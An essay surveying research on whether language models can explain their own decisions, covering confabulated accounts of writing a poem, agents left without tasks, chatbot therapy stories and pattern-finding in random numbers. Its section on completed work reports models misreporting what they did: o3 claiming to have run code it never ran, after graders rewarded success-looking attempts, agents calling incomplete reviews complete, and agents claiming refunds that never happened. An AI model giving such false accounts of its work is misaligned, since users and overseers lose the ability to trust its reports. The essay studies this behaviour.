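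Wu reports that models were more likely to accept the false statement when their original preference was weak. This would fit the near-tie example, but Wu didn't measure how strongly the models leaned towards each response. Wu counted a preference as strong if it agreed with the choice of the people who had originally labelled the pair, and as weak if it disagreed. A model can be quite sure of a choice that those people rejected. Their labels are also an unreliable standard, since Wu's own participants agreed with them only 56.1% of the time. In every "weak" case, the false statement attributed to the model the response that the labellers had preferred, so some models may have accepted it because that response was better on a second look.

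A separate condition tested social pressure. Wu described the model's choice correctly, but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Wu excluded two others because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement about the choice. A model that gives in may still report its first choice correctly. But the reasons models gave for their first choice evidently did little to stop them from switching when told, without any argument, that the other response was better.

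### Does re-reading a transcript test self-knowledge?

The model's original letter stayed in the transcript in every version of the experiment, so a model could catch the false statement by looking back. Another model, or a person who had never seen the pairs, could do the same. A model that misses the false statement may have read carelessly or may be going along with the user. Neither catching nor missing the statement shows whether the model knows why it made the choice.

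When the software settles a choice by drawing one letter, the result exists only in the transcript. Reading it there is therefore the right way for a model to find out what it chose. A more self-aware model would have no better way, although Wu's contrast between text matching and "genuine self-monitoring" suggests that it would.

Deleting the letter wouldn't produce a clean test either, because the model could compare the two responses again and name the winner. Wu ran the models at temperature 0, where a repeated comparison should nearly always give the same result, so a model could correctly name its earlier choice without any memory of it. With sampling, repeating the comparison is unreliable for close choices. In the novelist's 55–45 case, a second draw would match the first only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505), and with the letter gone, the model would have no record of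 the first.

Models treat text differently when they take it to be their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) reports that models tended to stick with an earlier answer when they could see it. This tendency was much weaker when the prompt attributed the same answer to another model of similar size. The models were responding to a label in the text, though, and a false label could have the same effect. A prefill experiment is needed to test whether a model can tell its own words from words that someone else has inserted in their place.

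### Explaining a mistake after hearing the answer

Models can also explain their errors fluently once someone has told them the truth. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested this with a request that the evidence hardly settles. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers to an exam question about happiness. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously about happiness as a concept with many interpretations, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match each answer to an age and sex and to state their confidence. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked what had led the model to its original guesses.

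The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions where Lee said nothing about the source of the texts. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The last column shows how many of all the explanations contained "stereotype" or a related word.

| Model | Correct matches | Mean confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
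| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes far more often than any other model, and it opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. It was also the least accurate and most confident model. Lee concludes that explanations like these are better read as a kind of plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer.

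The contrast between the models is partly a result of how Lee counted. The count included explanations from sessions where the model had been right and had no error to explain, so the least accurate model had the most occasions to mention stereotyping. GPT-4o is a better comparison for DeepSeek V4 because it was wrong about as often, and it almost never used the word. The two models evidently write about their errors in different styles, but this doesn't show whether either has any insight into them. Lee acknowledges that the study used only three texts, that the word count doesn't separate self-criticism from other uses of the word, and that each session started afresh, so no model could learn from earlier ones.

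DeepSeek's diagnosis may be correct. In 38 of 42 sessions it assigned the teenager's answer to one of the adults, as one would expect from a stereotype linking formal writing with age. But anyone who saw the guesses next to the true ages could make the same diagnosis. A researcher could test whether the diagnosis rests on more than that comparison by revealing false ages and checking whether the model still attributes its guesses to stereotyping.

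GPT-5.6 Sol refused to match the answers in 15 sessions. In some of them, its stated reason was that nobody can reliably infer age or sex from an anonymous writing sample.

### Supplying what a rejected candidate lacked

Some reasons are specific enough to test by changing what they cite. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave open models questions with four or six candidate answers, each with a short profile. After choosing, the model had to name the candidate it had ruled out and what was missing from that candidate's profile.

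In an early trial, models volunteered a reason of this kind on 20.8% of items and gave one on 72.5% when Rastogi asked for it. Their accuracy was the same either way. In about 32% of the cases where a model named a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact. Those reasons misdescribed the text the model had been given, whether or not they affected its decision.

One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, a film the question wasn't about, because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying the director had died in 2010, which was untrue of this film but supplied the missing information, and asked the question again in a new conversation. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When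 Rastogi added an unrelated sentence instead, the model kept its original choice. It also kept that choice when either sentence was added to the profile of a film it hadn't mentioned.

In the run with three models and four candidates, the relevant and unrelated sentences had different effects on only 32 of about 380 items. On 25 of these, only the relevant sentence moved the model to the rejected candidate, and on the other 7, only the unrelated one did. This ratio of about 3.6 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021 after correction for twelve comparisons). But it fell to 2, and was no longer significant, among items where the two sentences read about equally naturally. The difference was also not significant with six candidates, or with three other models.

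Rastogi's clearest result involved only the unrelated sentence. With six candidates, adding that sentence to the rejected candidate made the model choose it on 36 items where adding the sentence to the unmentioned candidate had no such effect. The reverse happened on 9 items. Before any editing, the rejected candidate was on average more than twice as probable as the unmentioned one, so it was often the runner-up. When the decision was close, almost any change might be enough to make the model choose the rejected candidate, though Rastogi's test of this was too small to settle it.

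If a model changes its choice after receiving a missing fact, this shows that it can use the fact, but not that it originally passed over the candidate because the fact was missing. Rastogi therefore concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

### Whether such reasons are explanations at all

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons a model gives for its output do not explain how it produced that output. The model writes them in the same way as any other text. A real explanation would have to draw on the training data, weights or internal activity that produced the output, and if the model can't use that information while writing its reasons, they can't reflect it. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they discuss. Asking for the answer and the explanation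 in one prompt may improve the answer, but in his view the explanation still isn't based on how the model produced the answer.

Sarkar's argument is conditional. A model can't inspect its weights or training data as a person might read a file, but when it writes E it can draw on stored results from the calculation that produced O. The argument therefore shows that E need not be connected to what caused O, but leaves open the possibility that it is.

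Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found evidence of one. They had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar case with one or two details changed. If a_0 is the accuracy of these predictions without the explanation and a_1 the accuracy with it, the score is

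(a_1 − a_0) / (1 − a_0),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 80% to 85%, for example, scores 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

To test whether a sensible explanation from any source would help with such predictions, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These substitutes also helped, but scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower. Most of the benefit thus came from information that another model could supply, and a small part depended on the model explaining itself.

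Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also asked how much of the shortfall came from randomness, since nobody can fully predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the failures on these tasks. It would matter more for a request like the novelist's, where the possible answers are almost equally likely.

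Models have more trouble when they must say what change would have reversed their decision. According to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), they tend to offer changes so large that the reversal is trivial, while smaller changes are less likely to work. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better, and that one way of prompting for reasons made the proposed changes more like human ones but less faithful.

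### What people want when they ask why

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that a person who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that, if true, make sense of the answer, rather than an account of what caused it. A model can give such reasons, and they can be correct even though they don't trace its internal activity. Choi adds that people explain themselves the same way, since nobody answers by reporting what their neurons did.

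Sarkar agrees that people rarely explain themselves at the level of mechanisms, and that users mostly need help with a decision. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and an account of how the model works would only get in the way. But he objects to presenting such help as an explanation of the model's behaviour. He cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking the same system, which replied that one of them was real and could be found in legal databases.

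The comparison with neurons leaves out a common kind of claim. The shopper who credited the knit of identical stockings wasn't talking about her brain, but she was still wrong about why she chose them. People who give a reason for a choice often imply that it influenced them, which can be false even when the reason is a good one. The novelist can assess the justification "*The Salt Road* is memorable" by thinking about the title, but that can't confirm "I chose it because it is memorable," which is also a claim about what happened.

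On Sarkar's view, the novelist can use the model's reasons as prompts for her own judgement, but can't conclude anything from them about how the model chose. He would have the chatbot say that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer. Mayne and colleagues' findings suggest that this disclaimer is too sweeping for some tasks, though they don't show that any particular explanation is accurate.

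On Choi's view, if the reasons are true and matter to the novelist, she can conclude that *The Salt Road* is a reasonable title, but not that it is the better one. The model could have made an equally good case for *Harbour Lights*, and probably would have if the random draw had selected that title. The justification reply is strongest when the reasons settle the answer, as in arithmetic, and weakest in a near-tie.

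Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, would credit a model only with the strongest claim that the evidence supports, a rule that fits both views. Wang discusses models that account for human decisions, and separates predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it. A model can predict a choice well and give a persuasive rationale without having found the cause of the choice. By Wang's rule, the novelist's model gets credit only for a rationale when it lists merits.

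In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also recommend treating a model's reasons as arguments for people to evaluate. Because the same request can produce different answers and explanations, they advise against judging faithfulness from a single run. Yet they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an argument can be useful whatever its source. Which view is right depends on the action. Suppose a model that screens job applications tells an applicant it rejected her because she lacked a certificate. The employer can ask whether the job requires one, and can overrule the model without knowing how it reached its decision. But if the applicant spends a year earning the certificate, it will help her with the same model only if lacking it had counted against her.

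## Inventing a process, a purpose or a personal history

When a user asks a model how it wrote something, the reply may describe events that never took place, whereas an explanation of why it chose a book title at least refers to a title that exists. In late 2024, for example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a poem about elephants. It wrote six lines in rhyming couplets, then listed six steps it said it had taken.

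### The making of the elephant poem

Gemini could not have done some of the things it described. Other claims loosely match something that happens in a language model, and a reader can check a few against the poem. Most of the steps mix these kinds of claims.

| Claimed step | Gemini could not do this | Loose counterpart in the model | Checkable in the poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Jotting down words and phrases | Thinking about what elephants are like | The four phrases it lists all appear |
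| Imagery | | Picturing a family on the savanna | Two lines describe the scene |
| Sound | | Associating elephants with trumpeting | One line mentions it |
| Theme | | Associating elephants with wisdom | Two lines mention it |
| Structure and rhyme | | Choosing a rhyme scheme | The poem is short and rhymes in pairs |
| Revision | Reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting it | | |

Gemini wrote the poem in a single pass and could not go back to change a word. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a claim to have adjusted the wording might make sense for a reasoning model, but this version of Gemini was not one.

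They call the loose counterparts a "highly charitable" interpretation. "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could stand for internal activity that represents those characteristics. The rhyme scheme may have been less a decision than a consequence of the opening, because once the first two lines rhymed, further couplets became more likely. (Models do plan some lines of verse ahead, so a real choice of rhyme isn't out of the question.)

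The checkable claims are true, but anyone who had read the poem could have made them. For example, Gemini said that it had jotted down phrases such as "gentle giants" and "wrinkled hide" while brainstorming, and every phrase it listed is in the finished poem. A person's notes would usually include something that the poem left out. Gemini probably took the phrases from the poem and presented them as earlier notes.

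Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the account most likely imitates the way people describe their writing. They offer it as a representative example and did not measure how often such accounts occur. A researcher could test their conclusion further by prefilling someone else's poem in place of Gemini's and asking the same question. If Gemini still reported brainstorming, imagery and revision, its account would not depend on having written the poem.

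### Agents with no task

The request for a poem left the details open but still set a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Agents are models that work in a loop and can use software tools. Each agent in the experiment ran for ten cycles, and its last reply in each cycle served as a private note to itself in the next. It could also store memories and message a human operator, who answered but did not start conversations.

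Szeider ran six models three times each: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In seven of the 18 runs, including all six with OpenAI's models, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it devised experiments on its own behaviour. In the other seven, including all three with Opus, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

The low temperature settings, between 0 and 0.2, may have made repeated runs more alike, although Grok produced all three patterns at 0. The "no task" instructions also made curiosity part of the role by describing the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and telling it to choose what to explore.

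One o3 agent said it would build a knowledge base and began with ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with scent, and programmers copy this method to search for short paths. The agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark routes to avoid. It wrote out the algorithm, analysed a small case mathematically and wrote a test program in Python. It had no way to run the program, so it traced the steps in text and found four bugs.

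This agent's purpose counts as real here because it appears near the start of the transcript and the later work follows from it. If asked in cycle eight what it was trying to do, the agent could have read the answer in its notes. Editing the goal in an early note and rerunning the later cycles would show how much the work depended on that goal.

Near the end of its run, a Gemini agent predicted that its first action in cycle nine would be to message the operator about predictability. When the cycle began, it read its stored description of itself instead. It said it had "felt a strong internal pull" to return to its core identity before acting, and called the failed prediction an exciting discovery.

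The agent recorded an intention in its prediction and then did not follow it. It reported the pull only after acting, and nothing in Szeider's description of the run shows that this motive existed earlier. A more mundane explanation is that a cycle was always more likely to open with a look at memory, since Gemini's agents averaged 32 memory operations per run but only about five messages to the operator. The agent's next prediction was safer because it named only a broad category, "internal reflection", but the ten cycles ended before it could be tested.

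In the last experiment, Szeider replaced the model behind each agent after cycle ten, so that the new model inherited a history written by another model. The new model then rated its own experience on a scale from 1, for none, to 10, for something as rich as a human's. Grok 4's average rating was 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with Sonnet 4's. For o3, the averages were 1.0 and 5.3.

Grok was the same model in both cases, so the difference came from the history in the transcript. The model also mattered, because GPT-5 rated itself at just 3.7 when given the same Sonnet histories. Each figure averages only three histories, but a change from 1.0 to 9.3 covers most of the scale.

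### Chatbots as therapy clients

Therapists ask for a life story more directly. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) cast ChatGPT (versions based on GPT-5), Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 as clients and themselves as the therapist. They took their questions from a public list for therapists, covering early years, relationships, failures, work and the future. The researchers assured the models that they would be safe and heard, but never suggested that training had been painful.

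Gemini's replies described its initial training on text as "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once". They compared the later stage, in which training favours the responses people prefer, to an adolescence with strict parents, and described Gemini as having learned to fear the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Grok's replies described frustration at hitting invisible walls, and ChatGPT's described shame at having misled people. Anthropic's Claude repeatedly declined the role, replying that it had no feelings or inner experience to report.

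Gemini's autobiography also included a "specific memory" labelled the 100 Billion Dollar Error. In 2023 Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in an advertisement, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion. The most precise memory in the autobiography is therefore a widely reported news story about an older system.

The researchers then gave the models more than twenty psychological questionnaires, and the scores depended heavily on presentation. On a worry scale that runs from 16 to 80, ChatGPT in its extended thinking mode scored 80 when given one question at a time and 16 when given the whole questionnaire. Khadangi and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised complete questionnaires and then gave healthy answers. Gemini often recognised them too, but kept reporting symptoms.

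In a later version of the paper, from July 2026, Khadangi and colleagues report 525 further sessions designed to find out where the stories come from. They coded the answers for eleven themes, such as training, punishment and shame, constraints, and fear of replacement. They conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a tendency to organise descriptions of themselves around training, evaluation, limits and worth. In their view, the setting mainly determines whether the models express this tendency as confession or as technical description. They do not claim that the models are conscious or suffer.

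The researchers' evidence is that the themes recur. The themes appeared in the first answer of a new conversation, continued after the researchers told the models outright that the account was wrong, and also appeared in a mock performance review with no therapist or client.

A sceptic would say that the story comes from the role the chatbot is given. A therapy client is expected to have a childhood, parents and wounds, so a chatbot in that role describes the nearest available facts in those terms. The best evidence for this comes from the same study. In 100 sessions, the researchers kept the questions fixed and changed the interviewer's manner, then gave the models a standard anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

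| Interviewer's manner | Mean anxiety score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range for people |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Reflecting and reframing each answer, as in cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining to engage emotionally | 0.00 | 0% |

The score moved from 13 to zero because of the interviewer's manner. The models correctly named the questionnaire in every session, and their training was the same across conditions, so neither recognition nor training can explain the change.

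The evidence against the role-play reading is weaker than it seems. To test the effect of conversation history, the researchers asked each question in a fresh chat and found about as many themes overall as in continuous sessions. But the fresh chats removed only the earlier answers and kept the framing as therapy or interview. The researchers also stress that both kinds of session began with the same average number of themes, 2.33. We would expect this match, because the first answer in either kind of session has no earlier conversation to influence it.

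The coding also counted facts alongside inventions. An answer that mentions training or limits counts towards the themes, even though every chatbot has been trained and has limits. In one condition, the models had instructions to write in the third person and without emotion. Shame disappeared from all 175 answers, but 60% still mentioned training and 99% mentioned limits or constraints. The absence of shame proves little by itself, because the models had been told to leave emotion out. But much of what persisted across settings was ordinary information about language models, which can be explained without a hidden schema. In their own summary of ten tests, Khadangi and colleagues list none that contradicts the role-play explanation.

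The two readings are compatible up to a point. The models do return to a narrow set of themes, with some differences between families. Gemini's answers contained more shame, and Grok's more vigilance. This is a stable leaning, like GPT-4o's towards the number 7, and a model can have one without any record of what training was like. Khadangi and colleagues suggest comparing versions of a model from successive stages of training. This could show when the leaning appears, but showing that the story matches the training would still require separate evidence.

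### Claims of completed work

A chatbot's claim to have run a program is easier to check than its account of a childhood, because there is a record of whether the program ran. In April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that an early version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it explained a calculation that never took place by saying that it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

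OpenAI traced o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts during training. To fix this, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes this history and reports tests of twelve newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6.

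These models had tools, so a log recorded what each had done. Smyth and colleagues gave them five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by that lenient standard, the models left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), although all the material would have fitted in their context.

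In 409 of those 774 incomplete runs (53%), the final report described the review as complete. Another 213 reports (28%) didn't mention the gap, and only 152 (20%) disclosed it. Reports that falsely described the review as complete missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for reviews that had touched every file. Reports that disclosed the gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers could see that the review was incomplete.

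The three GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs and gave the reader a misleading impression in 94%. OpenAI's remedy dealt with impossible tasks, and these were possible but tedious, so the results don't show that the remedy failed at its purpose. Smyth and colleagues also had no figures for earlier OpenAI models on the same tasks. They had adjusted the tasks, mainly by testing Claude Opus, until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

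In a separate experiment, six of the models had to hand parts of the work to subagents, additional agents that report back to the main one. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those reviews that misled the reader rose from 81% to 94%, possibly because the main agent repeats what its subagents tell it. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

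Models also make false reports in simulated customer service. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 conversations in which models handled requests for an airline, a shop and a phone company. One airline agent told a customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database showed neither. Among failed conversations, 45% of the airline's and 47% of the shop's ended with a claim of success. Such claims ended about 6% of all conversations. Advani identified them by the wording of the last message in a failed task, so some may come from agents that made a change, but the wrong one.

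The figure for the phone company was 3%. The simulated customer in that setting could check the state of the account independently, which Advani suggests kept false claims down. But no other setting allowed this, and the phone company setting also differed from the others in other ways.

An invented observation can also lead to real actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a 2026 case in which an agent clicked on a web page but never captured what the page displayed. The agent said it could see the reservation details, then created two Google Calendar events with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed".

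The biggest change since the o3 investigation is that the model now also has access to evidence of what it did. The early o3 had no log of running code because it had run none. An agent that has skipped forty files can compare the list of files with the ones it opened. If it still claims a complete review, the false claim may be a confabulated explanation, written because reviews normally state that they are complete, or it may be a lie. Smyth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition, so their figures can't separate the two. According to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, models rarely state an intent to lie in their reasoning and then do it, and self-serving falsehoods without a stated intent are more common.

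### How the form of a text supplies the details

The elephant poem, the therapy sessions and the work reports all call for a familiar kind of text. A writer's account of a poem usually includes drafts and revision, a client's life story includes formative injuries, and an auditor's report lists what the auditor examined. Training text contains many examples of each, and a model learns from them which parts to include and in what order.

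The account then grows one piece at a time. If c is the transcript so far and e_1 to e_n are the sentences of the account, the probability of the whole account is

P(e_1, …, e_n | c) = P(e_1 | c) × P(e_2 | c, e_1) × … × P(e_n | c, e_1, …, e_{n−1}).

Nothing in this product represents what really happened. As with the secret number, a past event can affect the account only if it left a trace that the model can still use. The reading aloud that Gemini described never happened, so it left no trace. But a numbered list that opens with brainstorming is still likely to end with a step called "Revision", and the sentence after that heading has to describe some revising.

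Khadangi and colleagues measured this build-up. The number of themes per answer rose by 0.044 with each question when earlier answers stayed in the conversation, and fell by 0.037 when each question had a fresh chat. By the tenth question, those slopes produce a gap of about 0.7 themes per answer. The models could start the story without a long conversation, but their own earlier answers helped to sustain it.

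A model can follow the expected form of a report even when it contradicts a document the model has just read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. Reports that approved the proof restated the step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and said that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a standard argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the page.

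The same process produces accurate accounts when the transcript makes the facts plain. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents whose tools had failed to return a value. Depending on the instructions, the agents stated a value anyway, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool returned a clear failure message, and agents that received one reported the failure honestly.

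## Finding rules and meanings in material that has none

A user who asks a model to "explain the regularity" in a list of numbers implies that there is one. Linguists call this implied information a presupposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speakers use certain expressions, including definite phrases like "the regularity", to mark information as taken for granted. Listeners usually accept that information, which linguists call accommodation. For example, if a colleague mentions her sister, we conclude that she has one without asking for proof.

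The habit works well in conversation. But when the numbers came from a random generator, a request that implies they follow a rule is false, and the model may invent a rule to fit.

### Number series with and without a rule

*The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from Francis Bacon, who in 1620 described a human tendency to suppose more order in the world than there is. The study tested five models on 724 series of whole numbers in eight categories. Three categories had a simple rule: add a constant, multiply by a constant, or add steps that grow steadily. Another three followed the same rules with one number off by 1. The last two were random, and in one of them the numbers always increased.

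The researchers gave each model the request "Please explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence", followed by five numbers and dots. They also told it not to list all the numbers together in its answer. OpenAI's o3, one of the five models, then judged every answer, using the series and a description of how the researchers had generated it. The four possible verdicts were a correct rule that matched the researchers' own, a correct rule that differed from it, an incorrect rule, and a statement that the series was random. In a trial on 21 answers, o3 disagreed with the researchers only once about whether an answer was acceptable.

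All five models found the rule in every series with a constant step. On the 100 fully random series, their average success rate was 26.8%. The average rose to 78.0% after Ishikawa and colleagues added to the prompt that a model that found no significant regularity "may respond that it is a random series".

The share of answers that called these series random rose from 12.8% to 75.8%. Both figures are lower than the success rates because a rule also counted as a success if it happened to fit the numbers. Subtracting one from the other shows what the models did with the 100 random series:

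| Model | Original prompt: "random" | Fitting rule | Wrong rule | "Random" allowed: "random" | Fitting rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 92 | 83 | 0 | 17 |
| o3 | 28 | 24 | 48 | 87 | 7 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 14 | 29 | 57 | 93 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 14 | 69 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 86 | 0 | 14 |

Llama 3.3 gave a wrong rule for every random series until the prompt mentioned another possible answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly benefited. It called more series random under the new prompt, but it gave fewer rules that fit and just as many wrong ones.

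When the prompt allowed "random" as an answer, success on the three orderly categories stayed the same or rose slightly. This suggests that models did not say "random" more often simply because the prompt offered it, since they would then have missed more real rules. However, o4-mini also answered "random" for 59 of the 100 series whose steps would have grown steadily except for one wrong number, such as 4, 8, 11, 16, 22, where the 8 should be a 7. Ishikawa and colleagues counted "random" as a success on these series, so o4-mini's score rose from 64% to 86%, while the share of its answers that gave an acceptable rule fell from 64% to 27%.

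Ishikawa and colleagues suspect that the models have a kind of compulsion to answer. When o3 judged its own 100 answers on random series, it accepted only 52, and the researchers conclude that it had offered rules it could recognise as wrong. The comparison isn't quite fair, because o3 was told that the series were random only when it was judging. The models were current in the spring of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

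Wording has a similar effect on factual questions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and wrote five requests for each, which presupposed the claim with increasing strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for it. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average across the five levels, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level.

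The researchers also read 240 answers that supported false claims. About 12% made up evidence outright, nearly always when the user had asked for writing that supported the claim. Some of those users might have wanted only advocacy, as a debating student would, but that doesn't excuse inventing evidence.

### When "there is no pattern" is the right answer

One of the random series was 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. GPT-4.1 explained it as alternately adding 31 and subtracting 24. The first three numbers had to fit this rule, because its two steps came from them (2 + 31 = 33 and 33 − 24 = 9). The fourth number was the first that could test the rule. It should have been 9 + 31 = 40, but it was 25.

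GPT-4.1 evidently took its rule from the numbers, so shuffling them would probably have produced a different one, but its claim that the rule covers the whole series is unfounded. Other wrong rules had less to do with the numbers. o3 and o4-mini explained various series using atomic numbers, football players, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash offered a rule that fits the same series. The series starts with 2 and 33, and after that the nth number is (2n − 3)², plus 2 if n is odd and at least 5. That gives 3² = 9, 5² = 25 and 7² + 2 = 51. But the rule just copies the first two numbers and adds an exception to reach the last.

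Some rule of this sort always exists. For any five numbers, a polynomial of degree four or less passes through all of them. For this series it is

p(n) = 2 + 31(n−1) − 55(n−1)(n−2)/2 + 95(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/6 − 125(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)/24.

To build the formula, we start with the first number, 2. The next term is zero when n = 1, so we can choose its coefficient, 31, to match the second number without changing the result for the first. Each later term is zero at all the earlier positions, so we can match one number at a time until all five fit.

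The polynomial gives −68 as the sixth number, whereas Gemini's rule gives 81. We could also add a term that is zero at the first five positions and choose its coefficient to produce any sixth number. The five numbers therefore fit infinitely many rules that give different sixth numbers.

"There is no pattern" is more useful if it means that no rule is much simpler than the list itself, since some rule fits every finite list. The series 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 has a pattern in this sense because a starting number and a step are enough to generate all five numbers. A polynomial can be fitted to any five numbers, but it generally needs five coefficients, which makes it no simpler than the list.

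By this standard, some random series do have a slight pattern. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 pointed out that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 each time and those in even positions rise by 24. The second half of this rule is trivial, because there are only two numbers in even positions and any two numbers differ by some amount. The equal spacing of the first, third and fifth numbers is a real but unremarkable coincidence. It would occur in about one series in 200 if every number from 1 to 99 were equally likely at each position. A model that can try hundreds of kinds of rule will often find one that fits by chance.

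Ishikawa and colleagues scored more generously than this, accepting any description that did not contradict the numbers, even if it couldn't reproduce them. In the trial of the judge, they marked Gemini correct for saying that each number in 4, 13, 22, 32, 40 comes from adding an amount from a repeating four-step cycle. Five numbers have four steps between them, so the description is true of every series in the experiment.

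For the series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, a good answer would be that no simple rule is apparent and that more numbers would help. Calling the series random would be correct in this case, but five numbers are not enough to establish that.

### Connections between groups, companies and events

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models infer connections that the evidence doesn't support. For each of three tasks, they recruited 100 people and collected 100 answers from each of nine models.

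In one task, the participant reads 39 statements about two groups of forest animals and chooses a teammate from one group. The larger group has 18 favourable statements, such as one about a squirrel who shared his winter nuts, and 8 unfavourable ones. The smaller group has 9 and 4, the same ratio. In another task, the participant buys stock in one of two companies. One has 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable statements, and the other has 8 and 4.

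In the remaining task, respondents rate how connected two events are on a scale from 1 to 7. In one scenario, emails between your boss and a coworker surge the day before you are refused a promotion. In the other, the families of three construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices.

Mai and colleagues score an unsupported relation as the strength the participant perceives minus the strength the evidence supports. Neither can be observed directly, so they use substitutes. For the two choices, the score is 0.5 minus the share of participants who pick the group or company with fewer statements. For the ratings, it is the average rating minus 4, the point labelled "uncertain". The table gives the results before subtraction.

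| | Chose smaller animal group | Chose smaller company | Mean connection rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
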